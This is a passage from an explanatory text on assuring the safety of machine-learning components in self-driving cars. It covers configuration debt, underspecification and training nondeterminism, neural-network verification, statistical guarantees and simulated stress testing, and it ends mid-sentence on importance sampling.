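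Machine learning adds a way for settings to interact that isn't visible in any single module. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by engineers at Google, calls this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything." If the distribution of one input to a model shifts, training may change the importance of all the others. The paper applies the principle to learning settings, data selection and "essentially every other possible tweak". It argues from experience with Google's systems and reports no experiment, but the mechanism is easy to work through by hand.

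The car from the earlier braking budget needs about 14.5 metres to stop for a pedestrian from 25 mph. The other figures in this example are invented. Suppose the car's perception module reports distances 10% too short. The planning team doesn't know this, but it sees the car braking too early, so it shortens the distance that triggers braking until the car stops well in tests. The trigger ends up at a reported 13.5 metres, which is really 15 metres. A year later the perception team corrects the distance error. Its module now passes every test by a wider margin, and the planner's code hasn't changed. But the car now starts to respond at a true 13.5 metres and is still moving at more than 8 mph when it reaches the pedestrian.

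Sculley and colleagues describe this case in general terms. When a model has been fitted to a badly calibrated signal, correcting the signal has damaging effects downstream. They also describe a "correction cascade", in which a team leaves a flawed model alone and trains a second model to correct its output. With enough such layers, improving any single component makes the whole system worse.

Combining several models doesn't remove the problem. A combination works largely because its models make different errors, so an update that makes one model more accurate can still harm the combination if its remaining errors are ones the other models also make. In a car, an update that improves the camera's results may therefore reduce the protection the lidar provides against the camera's errors.

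Sculley and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, freezing a version of an input until someone has vetted its replacement, and monitoring predictions for changes on separate slices of the data. But a frozen input becomes outdated, and monitoring slices only reveals changes in cases that someone thought to separate out. Neither remedy restores the old assumption that unmodified code behaves as it did before, so retesting after an update becomes a large task of its own.

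### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a good test score often doesn't determine a model's behaviour. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on the usual kind of held-out test data. The pipeline returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and they may behave very differently on other data.

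The simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, early case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference, not β and D separately. With invented values, β = 0.5 and D = 5 give a growth rate of 0.3, and so do β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both fit the first weeks equally well, but at the peak the first model has 23% of the population infected at once and the second has 40%. More early data of the same kind would not show which is right.

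D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common neural network for classifying images. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the computer's random choices. They also prepared 30 copies of BiT, a larger model trained on more data, varying only the seed and starting values for the last phase of training. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, on the same photographs with severe artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

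| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies score almost the same on ordinary images, but the spread between the ResNet-50 copies' scores is more than 20 times as large on pixelated images. A copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on damaged ones. Average scores also hide disagreement about individual images. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

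With underspecification, the fault can differ from one trained copy of the network to another, so a developer who verifies one copy and then installs a retrained one has not verified the installed network. If the problem were misleading training data alone, every copy should have the same fault, and testing one would expose it in all of them.

In the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training set. The copies' results varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new-camera set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that its size didn't explain the difference. Two copies whose confidence was almost equally reliable on the four known cameras differed markedly in that reliability on the fifth.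 A car maker that changes camera suppliers could see the same effect in its pedestrian detector.

Underspecification is worse in some cases than in others. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark built from real changes of setting, found a standard deviation between runs of 2.0% on familiar data and 2.6% on unfamiliar data, excluding two datasets with small test groups. The spread may have stayed similar because the benchmark's training sets cover several settings and it selects models on a validation set from a different one. Developers of driving systems can do the same by training on several cities and seasons and validating on others. This helps only if the validation set resembles the unfamiliar conditions that matter, some of which nobody has thought of.

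Another option is to deliberately train models that disagree. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains a set of models that all fit the data but must rely on different features. The aim is to show how much the data leave undetermined and to find a model that performs better on data unlike the training data. Someone still has to choose among the models, and the ordinary test set can't provide the evidence for that choice.

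### The same training run, different weights

Even with the data, code and settings fixed, a second training run normally gives a different network. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues measured the differences by repeating each training run 16 times, using six networks and three image datasets. The experiments took 4,838 hours on graphics processors (GPUs).

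In the most extreme case, the 16 copies of a small network called LeNet5 ranged in accuracy from 8.6% to 99.0%. Four of them had learned little, and any developer would notice and discard those. After the researchers excluded such failures, the largest gap was 10.8 percentage points, between two copies of a similar network with accuracies of 87.8% and 98.6%.

Much of this variation is deliberate. Training starts from random weights, shuffles the examples, randomly alters images and randomly switches off parts of the network, all of which tend to improve the result. Fixing the random seed makes these choices repeatable. Pham and colleagues fixed the seed for a larger network, WideResNet, and trained 16 copies on the same hardware and software. The copies' accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%.

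The remaining variation came from techniques that speed up computing. Several processes prepare the data at once and may finish in a different order each time. The software tries several versions of an operation and keeps the fastest, which can differ from run to run. GPUs add numbers in whatever order they arrive, and the order can change the total because computers round. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real GPUs keep more digits, but training repeats such sums an enormous number of times, and each result affects the next step.

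The gaps for single categories were wider. The 16 fixed-seed copies of WideResNet recognised between 38.1% and 90.5% of the camels. These percentages match 8 and 19 correct answers out of 21, so the comparison may rest on very few images, and the widest gap among 100 categories is bound to be partly luck. Such gaps still matter for a pedestrian detector, because its overall accuracy can change by three points while its accuracy for people in wheelchairs changes far more.

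Other experiments also show that fixing the seed doesn't eliminate variation between training runs. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports training ResNet-50 50 times with one seed and 50 times with different seeds. The spread in accuracy with the single seed was 74% of the spread with different seeds.

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) found that variation in low-level software libraries can matter as much as changing all the starting weights.

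Engineers can force a computer to repeat its arithmetic exactly, but this can slow training. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that training a small network 1,000 times without random starting values produced 1,000 different sets of weights. Deterministic operations increased the time per training run from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds. The paper also found some variation when a trained network processes data, so repeating a test on a frozen network may not give exactly the same result.

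Repeating a training run exactly is useful for finding bugs and for showing an auditor where a set of weights came from, but it doesn't make the network less arbitrary. A fixed seed produces the same one of D'Amour's equally good models every time, until someone adds even one image to the training data.

Recent results on driving models are mixed, and they come from only two or three training runs per model, compared with the 30 or 50 that D'Amour and colleagues had. PRISM's noisy collision rates came from two runs. *CLOVER* (2026) trained its planner with three seeds, and the overall scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded driving, differed by less than 0.02 points. This is good evidence that one planner's average score is stable, but it doesn't show whether the three copies fail in the same scenes. The ResNet-50 copies disagreed a lot even though their averages were nearly equal.

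Collision counts are hard to compare because collisions are rare. *MOVER* (2026) counted 29 collisions for one model and 18 for another among 15,357 checks of planned paths. That is a drop of more than a third, but a gap at least that large would appear about 14% of the time if the two models were equally good. This calculation assumes that collisions are independent, and the paper notes that one bad plan can produce several. Many developers don't measure variation between training runs. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) states that its benchmark results come from one selected network, partly because the full evaluation is resource-intensive. In a survey of 901 researchers and practitioners by Pham and colleagues, 83.8% didn't know, or weren't sure, that training could vary with the seeds fixed.

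### Hand-tuned code and the Tempe crash

Replacing the network with hand-written rules would solve the traceability problem, but many of the other problems would remain. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* (Lim and Taeihagh, 2019) describes a steering method called Pure Pursuit, in which the car constantly steers towards a point some distance ahead on its path. The car cuts corners if that distance is too long and weaves if it is too short. Although the distance is a single number with an obvious meaning, it is difficult to find a value that works well throughout a drive.

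Mistakes in such numbers are common. In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia and colleagues (2020) classified 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, and found that incorrect configuration was among the most frequent causes. The existence of ROCAS, the tool that searches Apollo's settings for the ones behind a crash, also suggests that such mistakes are common. Sculley and colleagues report that configuration can have far more lines than the program itself, and that engineers often treat it as an afterthought and may not see testing it as important. They also complain that systems store settings as bare numbers, without showing whether a value is a threshold or a multiplier.

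The 2018 Tempe crash shows how a few hand-written rules can interact. Uber's software discarded its record of the woman's earlier movement each time it changed her label, which made the wrong labels serious. A single wrong label need not have been, since a car should avoid a bicycle as well as a pedestrian. Abrecht and colleagues say that unstable output from frame to frame causes difficulty for the trackers that receive it. A metric that scores each frame separately can miss this instability.

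Two rules then kept the car from braking hard: the one-second delay, and the ban on emergency braking when it could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. A rough calculation of how they interact uses the NTSB's figures of 1.2 seconds of warning and a 39 mph impact speed. It also assumes that the car held that speed, could brake at 7 m/s², and needed 0.2 seconds to build brake pressure. These assumptions are invented, so the results are only illustrative.

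| Rules in force | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| Both | 39 mph |
| Only the one-second delay | 39 mph |
| Only the ban on braking that can't prevent the crash | 39 mph |
| Neither | 17 mph |

The delay and the build-up of pressure together take all 1.2 seconds. Without the delay, the car still can't stop in time, so the second rule forbids the attempt. An engineer who removed one rule at a time would conclude that neither made any difference. Each rule also had a sensible purpose on its own, and a code review could have confirmed that it did what its author intended.

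The hand-written code did at least give the delay a name and a value, so investigators could identify it afterwards and Uber could change it. If a network had learned a similar delay from its training data, investigators might have established that the delay existed without finding where in the network it arose.

### The case for larger networks

Defenders of large networks can reply that this is the wrong measure of safety. A big network trained on varied data may be impossible to inspect, but it is the safer choice if it copes with new situations better than a small set of rules. It may also behave more smoothly. Rules can change behavior abruptly, as when a changed label erases a pedestrian's history, while a network trained on millions of examples can learn a gradual response.

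The experiments support the claim about average performance. In D'Amour's tests, the larger BiT model classified 55.5% of pixelated images and 46.2% of low-contrast images correctly, compared with 19.7% and 9.1% for ResNet-50. Copies of BiT gave different answers on 6% of ordinary images, compared with 16% for copies of ResNet-50. Improvements of that size would be useful in a pedestrian detector at dusk. BiT also had more training data, so the comparison doesn't show that extra weights alone caused the improvement. Both models are neural networks, so the tests don't compare neural networks with rules. The best argument for neural networks over rules is the one from the previous section, that nobody can write a rule that recognises every pedestrian.

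Consistency did not improve in the same way. The spread between copies fell from 2.4 to 0.8 points on pixelated images but rose from 0.8 to 1.9 points on low-contrast ones. That 1.9-point spread is about 20 times the spread on ordinary images. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that as models grow, underspecification may account for a larger share of the improvement that is still possible.

The claim about smoothness is weaker. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which pasting a guitar onto a picture of a monkey made a network detect a person. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified mathematical model of a very wide network. They could choose a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled the error of one trained model but barely changed the error of other models with the same test score. Every model was vulnerable to some such shift, and the random choices in its training determined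 which one.

Some apparent generalisation also comes from familiarity with the test locations. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) trained two driving models, with three seeds each, on an ordinary split of the data and on one that kept the test locations out of training. DiffusionDrive scored 6.0 points higher with the ordinary split. The gain was 6.9 points at places where the ordinary training data included a drive, but only 0.7 elsewhere, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect held for every pairing of seeds, so chance variation in training doesn't explain it. Familiarity is a real benefit for a robotaxi that stays on streets it has already recorded, but a developer who wants to add a neighbourhood can't rely on the higher score.

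Changing the dataset can degrade performance even more. De Candido trained lane-change predictors on one public motorway dataset and tested them on another, which reduced accuracy by up to 70%. Both datasets would fit an ODD loosely worded as "motorway driving".

The case for larger networks is therefore good for choosing a detector, but much weaker for showing that the chosen one meets a limit of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters. A model that is better on average may still have a persistent blind spot for 1 person in 1,000, and test results from related networks can't rule that out. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every required behaviour that ordinary test data don't guarantee. For a car, that means testing the exact network it will use, under conditions chosen for how dangerous they are as well as how common.

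## Proving properties of a trained network

Testing a pedestrian detector shows only how it behaves on the images tested, whereas a formal proof can cover images that nobody has run. The proof starts from a mathematically defined set of inputs X and set of safe outputs S, and establishes that the network's output lies in S for every input in X. For example, X could contain every version of one photograph in which each pixel is up to 1% brighter or darker, which is far more images than a computer could try one at a time. An attempted proof can also find a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output is outside S, or run out of time without an answer.

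### Three methods on a two-neuron network

Many networks use a simple unit called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Two of them make a network small enough to check by hand:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

Suppose a developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest form of bound propagation passes ranges of values through the network. Each ReLU's input is between −1 and 1, so its output is between 0 and 1, and the sum of the two outputs is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both neurons to output 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

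Branching fixes this by splitting the problem at x = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, the first neuron gives x and the second gives 0, so y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives −x, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1, a tighter bound than the developer needed.

A better form of bound propagation bounds each term by a linear function of x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so the method proves y ≤ 1 without a split. But for y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) over the same range, the best straight-line bounds give 0.75, while the true maximum is 0.5. Splitting at x = 0 lowers the bound to 0.5.

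Exact solving gives each neuron a switch. When the switch is on, the neuron's input must be at least zero and its output equals its input. When it is off, the input must be at most zero and the output is zero. Once every switch is set, the network is a linear formula, and a solver can find its maximum exactly. The first example has two switches, so there are four combinations of settings. "Both on" and "both off" are possible only at x = 0, where y = 0, and each of the other two gives a maximum of 1.

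Practical tools combine these methods. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best entries have converged on computing linear bounds on graphics processors and branching where the bounds are too loose. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also uses exact solving for smaller networks.

### Doubling with every neuron

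Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons can produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools avoid most of these cases because the bounds often show that a neuron is on for the whole input set or off for the whole input set, so they don't need to split on it. The bounds show this for more neurons when the input set is smaller, which makes proofs about tiny changes to an image much easier than proofs about large ones.

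No known method avoids the doubling in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Proposed solutions to NP-complete problems, which include many in scheduling and logic, are quick to check, but nobody has found a method that solves every instance of any of these problems quickly. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

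The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, someone has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds, where a clause might be "A or B or not C". If true is 1 and false is 0, the neuron ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 when that clause fails and 0 when it holds. Adding the outputs of one such neuron per clause gives the number of failed clauses. Once some extra neurons have ruled out inputs between 0 and 1, proving that this number never falls below 1 is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to prove such properties of every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. VNN-COMP uses 100 networks built this way to test verification tools, because the right answers are known in advance.

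NP-completeness describes the worst case, so the only way to learn whether a particular driving network is hard to verify is to try to verify it.

### What the tools handle

VNN-COMP is an annual contest between verification tools. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 families of problems, with a time limit for each problem. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The organisers scheduled the 2026 contest for July in Lisbon.

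| Problem family (2025) | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | Ten properties of the turn advice over ranges of flight states |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel value |
| Indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | The label survives tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm |
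| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | The label survives small changes to every pixel |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | The label survives small changes to every pixel |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

People entered networks of these sizes, and a tool could run out of time on any of them. In the contest's main track, which left out the VGG-16, traffic-sign and transformer problems, α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082 others.

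NVIDIA's 250,000-weight steering network would fit well within this range. The vision-language models in some current cars would not, since even one billion weights is seven times the size of VGG-16. The contest is also further from driving than its parameter counts suggest. Most of its image networks take pictures of 64 × 64 pixels or smaller. Its transformers had only two or three layers, because their proposers cut them down to make verification feasible, and they classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The entry most like a pedestrian detector was a version of YOLO, an object detector, with the main part of the network replaced by a much smaller one and images of only 52 × 52 pixels as input. To pass, it needed at least one bounding box that kept finding the same object when the pixels changed slightly.

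The tools can also make mistakes. Kaulen and colleagues counted 5 answers from the second-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and none from the winner. They also found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. A car's processor may round differently again, so a proof about the network on a workstation may not hold in the car. In the long term, the organisers want to make each tool output a proof that a separate program can check.

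### A pixel change is easier to write down than a pedestrian

Most of the image properties in the table have the same form. X is the set of all pictures in which each pixel value differs from the corresponding value in a chosen picture x by at most a small number ε. For a 32 × 32 colour picture, X can be specified by listing a minimum and a maximum for each of 3,072 values. No such list exists for "every picture containing a pedestrian", for the same reason that engineers couldn't write the perception requirement.

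Raising ε doesn't solve this problem. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) points out that a set large enough to include a night-time version of a daytime picture also includes pictures that no camera could take. The network will probably fail on some of those, and such failures aren't evidence about driving at night.

A robustness proof also takes the network's original answer as its reference. If the detector misses a woman in a wheelchair in the original picture, a tool may be able to prove that the detector also misses her in every slightly altered copy. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) complain in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* that two early papers claimed "safety verification" of neural networks when they dealt only with this kind of robustness.

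Proofs are more relevant to safety when the network's inputs have a physical meaning. ACAS Xu takes five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, so an engineer can state what it should advise over a whole range of encounters. Some researchers try to give camera networks the same advantage by adding a network in front that generates images from a few numbers. In one VNN-COMP benchmark family, this generator produces a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the property to prove is that the camera network's estimate of the distance is close to the chosen value. The proof covers every image the generator can produce within the stated range, but it doesn't establish that real vehicles look like those images.

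### Certified steering between test conditions

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher describe weather with a single number. They recorded pairs of pictures in the CARLA simulator from exactly the same spot, one in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun. They then defined a blend:

picture(s) = clear + s × (degraded − clear), for s between 0 and 1

The number s sets the strength of the fog, from 0 for a clear picture to 1 for full fog. The tool has to bound the steering over this one unknown instead of thousands of separate pixels.

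The researchers trained four small networks that steer a car at a constant 20 mph from one camera. Two drove a highway loop and two drove an urban arterial road. On each road, one network had trained only in clear conditions and the other in all four. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. Each learned from a larger network, which the researchers didn't try to verify because bound propagation takes more computation as network size grows.

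The safety limit comes from geometry. The simulated car has 0.668 metres to spare on each side of its lane. At small angles, a constant steering error moves it sideways by

offset = speed² × time² × steering error ÷ (2 × wheelbase)

At a speed of 8.94 metres per second and with a wheelbase of 3.005 metres, a steering error of 0.84 degrees lasting 1.85 seconds uses up the whole margin. The tool therefore bounds how far the degraded picture can shift the network's steering from its steering with the clear picture. It averages this shift over points along the route, and the network passes if no choice of strengths, even a different one at each point, can push the average past 0.84 degrees. To tighten the bounds, the researchers split the range of s into 16 pieces at each point.

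The researchers also drove every network in every condition in simulation. The calculation agreed with the drives in 10 of 12 cases, excluding the clear condition, where the shift is zero by definition. It agreed in all six highway cases, but these are a weaker test because the researchers had chosen the 1.85 seconds to match the highway drives. They used the same figure on the arterial road, where four of the six cases agreed. In the other two, the network trained in all conditions kept its lane in fog and at night, but the calculation did not certify it. This is because each simulated drive has one fog strength throughout, whereas the proof allows the strength to vary across 133 points, and the researchers found sequences of strengths that push the average past the limit. Testing every combination of just ten strengths at each point would require 10¹³³ drives, whereas the calculation took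 a few minutes.

The paper's most interesting claim is that a network can fail at intermediate strengths of a condition even if it passes at full strength. The arterial network trained only in clear conditions would have passed a check at full strength alone, with an average shift of 0.69 times the limit in fog and 0.37 times in low sun. But at the worst strength across the whole range of blends, the shift was 1.01 times the limit in fog (s = 0.41) and 1.87 times in low sun (s = 0.60). Ghalan and colleagues note that the car left its lane in both conditions and attribute this to the intermediate strengths.

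That explanation doesn't fit the researchers' own experiment, in which the car left the lane in full fog and in full low sun even though the calculated shift was within the limit. Something the calculation omits must have caused those failures. One possible cause is that once the car starts to drift, it receives images from positions the researchers never recorded. Nobody has yet driven the car in intermediate strengths of fog or low sun, so the failures predicted there remain untested.

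The certificate also assumes that a half-and-half blend affects the network as thinner fog would. One reason to doubt this is that the researchers first tried a physical formula for fog that matched the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's fog. A blend might also look right but affect the network differently than thinner fog would. The method could not handle rain, because the simulator draws it with random changes over time.

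A certified network can also be close to failure. On the arterial road, the network trained in all conditions received a certificate for low sun, yet in one drive it strayed 2.19 feet from the lane centre, and the limit was 2.19 feet. The certificate covers only the shift that low sun adds, and the network had already strayed 1.30 feet in clear conditions.

### One proof for one set of weights

Bound propagation computes its bounds from the trained weights, so its result applies only to those weights. In the two-neuron example, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) stays below 1.5. If retraining changes the weight on the second neuron from 1 to 1.6, y reaches 1.6 at x = −1 and the property is false. The developer can keep the definitions of X and S, but has to run the proof again after every retraining, and the new network may fail. Ghalan and colleagues trained sixteen further versions of their all-conditions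 arterial network, using two sizes and eight random seeds. They tested these versions over 83 laps against a stricter standard than before, and none passed.

Engineers have to repeat a proof about a network when the network changes. This is one reason some prefer to prove properties of a simple run-time checker, which can stay the same.

### Probability in place of proof

When a system is too large for its properties to be proved, researchers can settle for a statistical guarantee. Kaindl and Kramer proposed calculating an upper bound on a network's true error rate and using it in the hazard analysis, much as engineers use failure rates for hardware. They report no experiments and concede that the theoretical bounds available in 2020 were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors.

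QuantiVA applies statistics to a whole driving system in a simulator. In *QUANTIVA*, Li, Qin and colleagues tested the method on Interfuser, which had ranked first on CARLA's public leaderboard. They described each traffic scene with up to 12 numbers, such as another car's speed, the distance at which it brakes, the amount of fog and the height of the sun. The requirement was that Interfuser always stay at least 0.2 metres from other road users.

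The method has four steps:

1. Run the simulator at many settings and record the smallest distance in each run.
2. Train a small network, called a surrogate, to predict that distance from the settings.
3. Draw fresh settings at random, run them, and record the surrogate's largest error, λ.
4. Prove that the surrogate's prediction minus λ is at least 0.2 metres for every setting in the range.

The last step is a formal proof of the kind described above. It is feasible because the surrogate has only two layers of 50 neurons, and on average it took about three seconds. The link from the surrogate back to Interfuser is statistical. Let ε be the share of settings where the surrogate's error may exceed λ, and η the accepted chance that the whole claim is wrong. The number of fresh runs K must satisfy

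K ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + 1)

Li and colleagues used ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, which requires 1,582 runs. If the proof succeeds, they can state with 99.9% confidence that Interfuser keeps its distance in at least 99% of settings.

If the proof fails, the method splits the range of the number that most affects the surrogate's predictions and tries each half separately. If it still can't finish the proof but no run broke the requirement, it gives a weaker rating based on the runs alone. Both ratings support the same claim about 99% of settings with 99.9% confidence, but the stronger one adds evidence that the distance varies predictably and stays a margin away from the limit.

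Of nine cases, two got the stronger rating over their whole range: one with a braking car ahead and one with a pedestrian walking ahead. Three more got at least the weaker rating. The other four, including both in which a car cut in, were unsafe. To check the ratings, a search program looked for failures in the four braking and pedestrian-following cases. It found none in the two cases with the stronger rating, but found 6 failures in 3,150 runs of one case with the weaker rating. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which allows failures in 1% of settings, so a case rated safe can still contain failures.

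The 1% allowance is far too large for the invented detector budget of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters. Setting ε to 1 in 10,000 would raise the requirement to about 158,000 runs for each case, or more than eight months of simulation at the paper's figure of 2.34 minutes for an ordinary run. At 1%, the average case took 390 hours, nearly all of it simulation.

QuantiVA also helped find faults. A very large λ means that the surrogate can't predict the car's behaviour, and when Li and colleagues looked into such cases, they found Interfuser stopping in the middle of the road. It stopped for red lights at any distance, and sometimes for red lights that didn't exist. An ordinary collision test would have counted these runs as successes because the stopped car kept its distance from other vehicles.

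In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2022) used an earlier version of the method to test a driving system called LAV. In 26 of 3,000 runs of a scene where another car ran a red light, LAV halted for no reason. The researchers discarded those runs and retrained the surrogate, and λ fell from 12.0 to 2.7. A guarantee calculated that way doesn't cover the system that would be driving, because that system still halts at random.

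QuantiVA doesn't need access to the weights, so an outside assessor could use it, but a retrained system still needs a fresh set of runs. Its guarantee assumes that the simulator behaves like the road and that the same settings always give the same result. Its percentages refer to settings drawn evenly from ranges that the researchers chose, such as 2 to 2.5 metres per second (about 5 mph) for the speed of the car ahead in the emergency-braking scene. Thick fog counts as much as clear air within such ranges, so "99% of settings" doesn't mean 99% of the times a real car would meet a braking vehicle. Li and colleagues accept that the method can't yet be used directly on real roads, where drawing conditions evenly is "difficult, if not impossible".

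## Testing in simulated scenarios

QuantiVA estimates how often a car would fail across evenly drawn settings. To estimate how often it would fail on a real road, engineers need to know how common each condition is. They usually organise their tests as scenarios. A scenario describes a sequence of traffic events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, with variables for speeds, gaps and other details. In a simulator, engineers can run scenarios that are too dangerous or rare to stage with a real car.

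### From an ODD to a failure rate

*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) works through the early steps for a car that parks itself. The safety goal is that the car never collides with a pedestrian while moving. The operational design domain limits the car to parking areas and to 2.8 metres per second (about 10 km/h), and sets minimum sizes for lanes and parking bays. In one scenario type, two people walk out from the bays. The nearer person may hide the other from the car, and the hidden person then steps into its path. Each choice of positions and speeds gives one concrete test, and a search program looks for choices that make the car fail.

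Those ranges specify what can happen but not how often. To estimate a failure rate, engineers need a longer procedure:

1. List the scenario types that can occur in the ODD, and how often each one does.
2. Give every variable a range and a frequency, from recorded traffic where possible.
3. Draw values according to those frequencies and run the simulator.
4. Score each run, for example by the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian, and count a failure if the score is below a limit.
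5. Divide failures by runs for each scenario type, multiply by how often that type occurs, and add up the results.

As an invented example, suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars once every 100 hours of driving, and the simulated car hits 20 of 100,000 such pedestrians. It would then hit one every 500,000 hours, which is twice the rate allowed by the earlier invented budget of one collision per million hours. If pedestrians actually step out every 50 hours, the same car would hit twice as many, and running more simulations wouldn't correct the estimate of how often they step out.

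### Any failure, the likeliest failure or the failure rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three aims of testing in simulation. Falsification means finding any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. Disturbances are things the tester controls, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failing sequence with the highest probability under a model of traffic. Failure probability estimation means estimating the total probability of all failing sequences.

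Finding any failure may be enough for a developer hunting for bugs, and finding the likeliest failure helps to decide which bug to fix first. But neither gives the overall failure rate, which is the only figure that can be compared with an acceptance criterion. Suppose the likeliest failing sequence has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and 900 others have a probability of 1 in a billion each. The total is 1 in a million, ten times the probability of the likeliest sequence.

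In *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020) trained a simulated pedestrian to provoke unsafe behaviour from a car with a simple collision-avoidance system. The pedestrian could move at up to 10 metres per second, a sprinter's pace. They proposed measuring the car's performance as the share of all scenarios, including those generated during training, in which it met the specification. The method can expose weaknesses, but this share isn't an estimate of safety on the road. It depends on how long the training lasts, because the pedestrian moves randomly at first and becomes more dangerous with training. It also isn't corrected for how rarely real people move like the simulated pedestrian.

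### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the likeliest failure, often with reinforcement learning. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. At each step, the search program chose six numbers for each pedestrian: acceleration in two directions, and errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. It received a reward according to three rules:

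- A collision earns 0.
- Running out of time without a collision earns −10,000, minus 1,000 times the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian.
- Every other step earns −log(1 + M), where M measures how far the chosen numbers are from a pedestrian's expected behaviour.

The large penalty makes finding a collision the priority. Its distance term helps early in the search, when no run has ended in a collision, by favouring near misses over wide ones. The small penalties then favour collisions that need the least unusual behaviour. For example, a step with M = 9 adds a penalty of about 2.3, and a step in which the pedestrian does exactly what the model predicts adds none.

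The search exploited a known flaw in the car's driving rule, which ignored anyone not yet in the road. Koren and colleagues had chosen a simple rule to test the search method, so the collisions aren't evidence about a commercial system. They also compared two ways of searching. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning found more probable failures than a tree search did, and it needed fewer simulator steps.

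The result depends on the pedestrian model, which assumes that the pedestrian on average keeps walking in a straight line and doesn't react to the car. Real pedestrians may stop, hurry or step back when they notice a car, so a different model could change which collision counts as most likely.

A failing sequence is also hard to read, because it may consist of hundreds of numbers. In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) searched for short logical descriptions of likely failures. For example, one description might be that an oncoming driver signals a turn within the first second and then drives straight on. An engineer can understand such a description and use it to generate many related tests. In a left-turn scenario, sequences generated from the best descriptions produced at least ten times as many failures as the comparison method, which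 chose disturbances at random but made unusual ones more common.

### Importance sampling

Plain sampling draws scenarios as often as they occur on the road. If the failure probability is p and engineers make n independent runs, the relative error of their estimate is about

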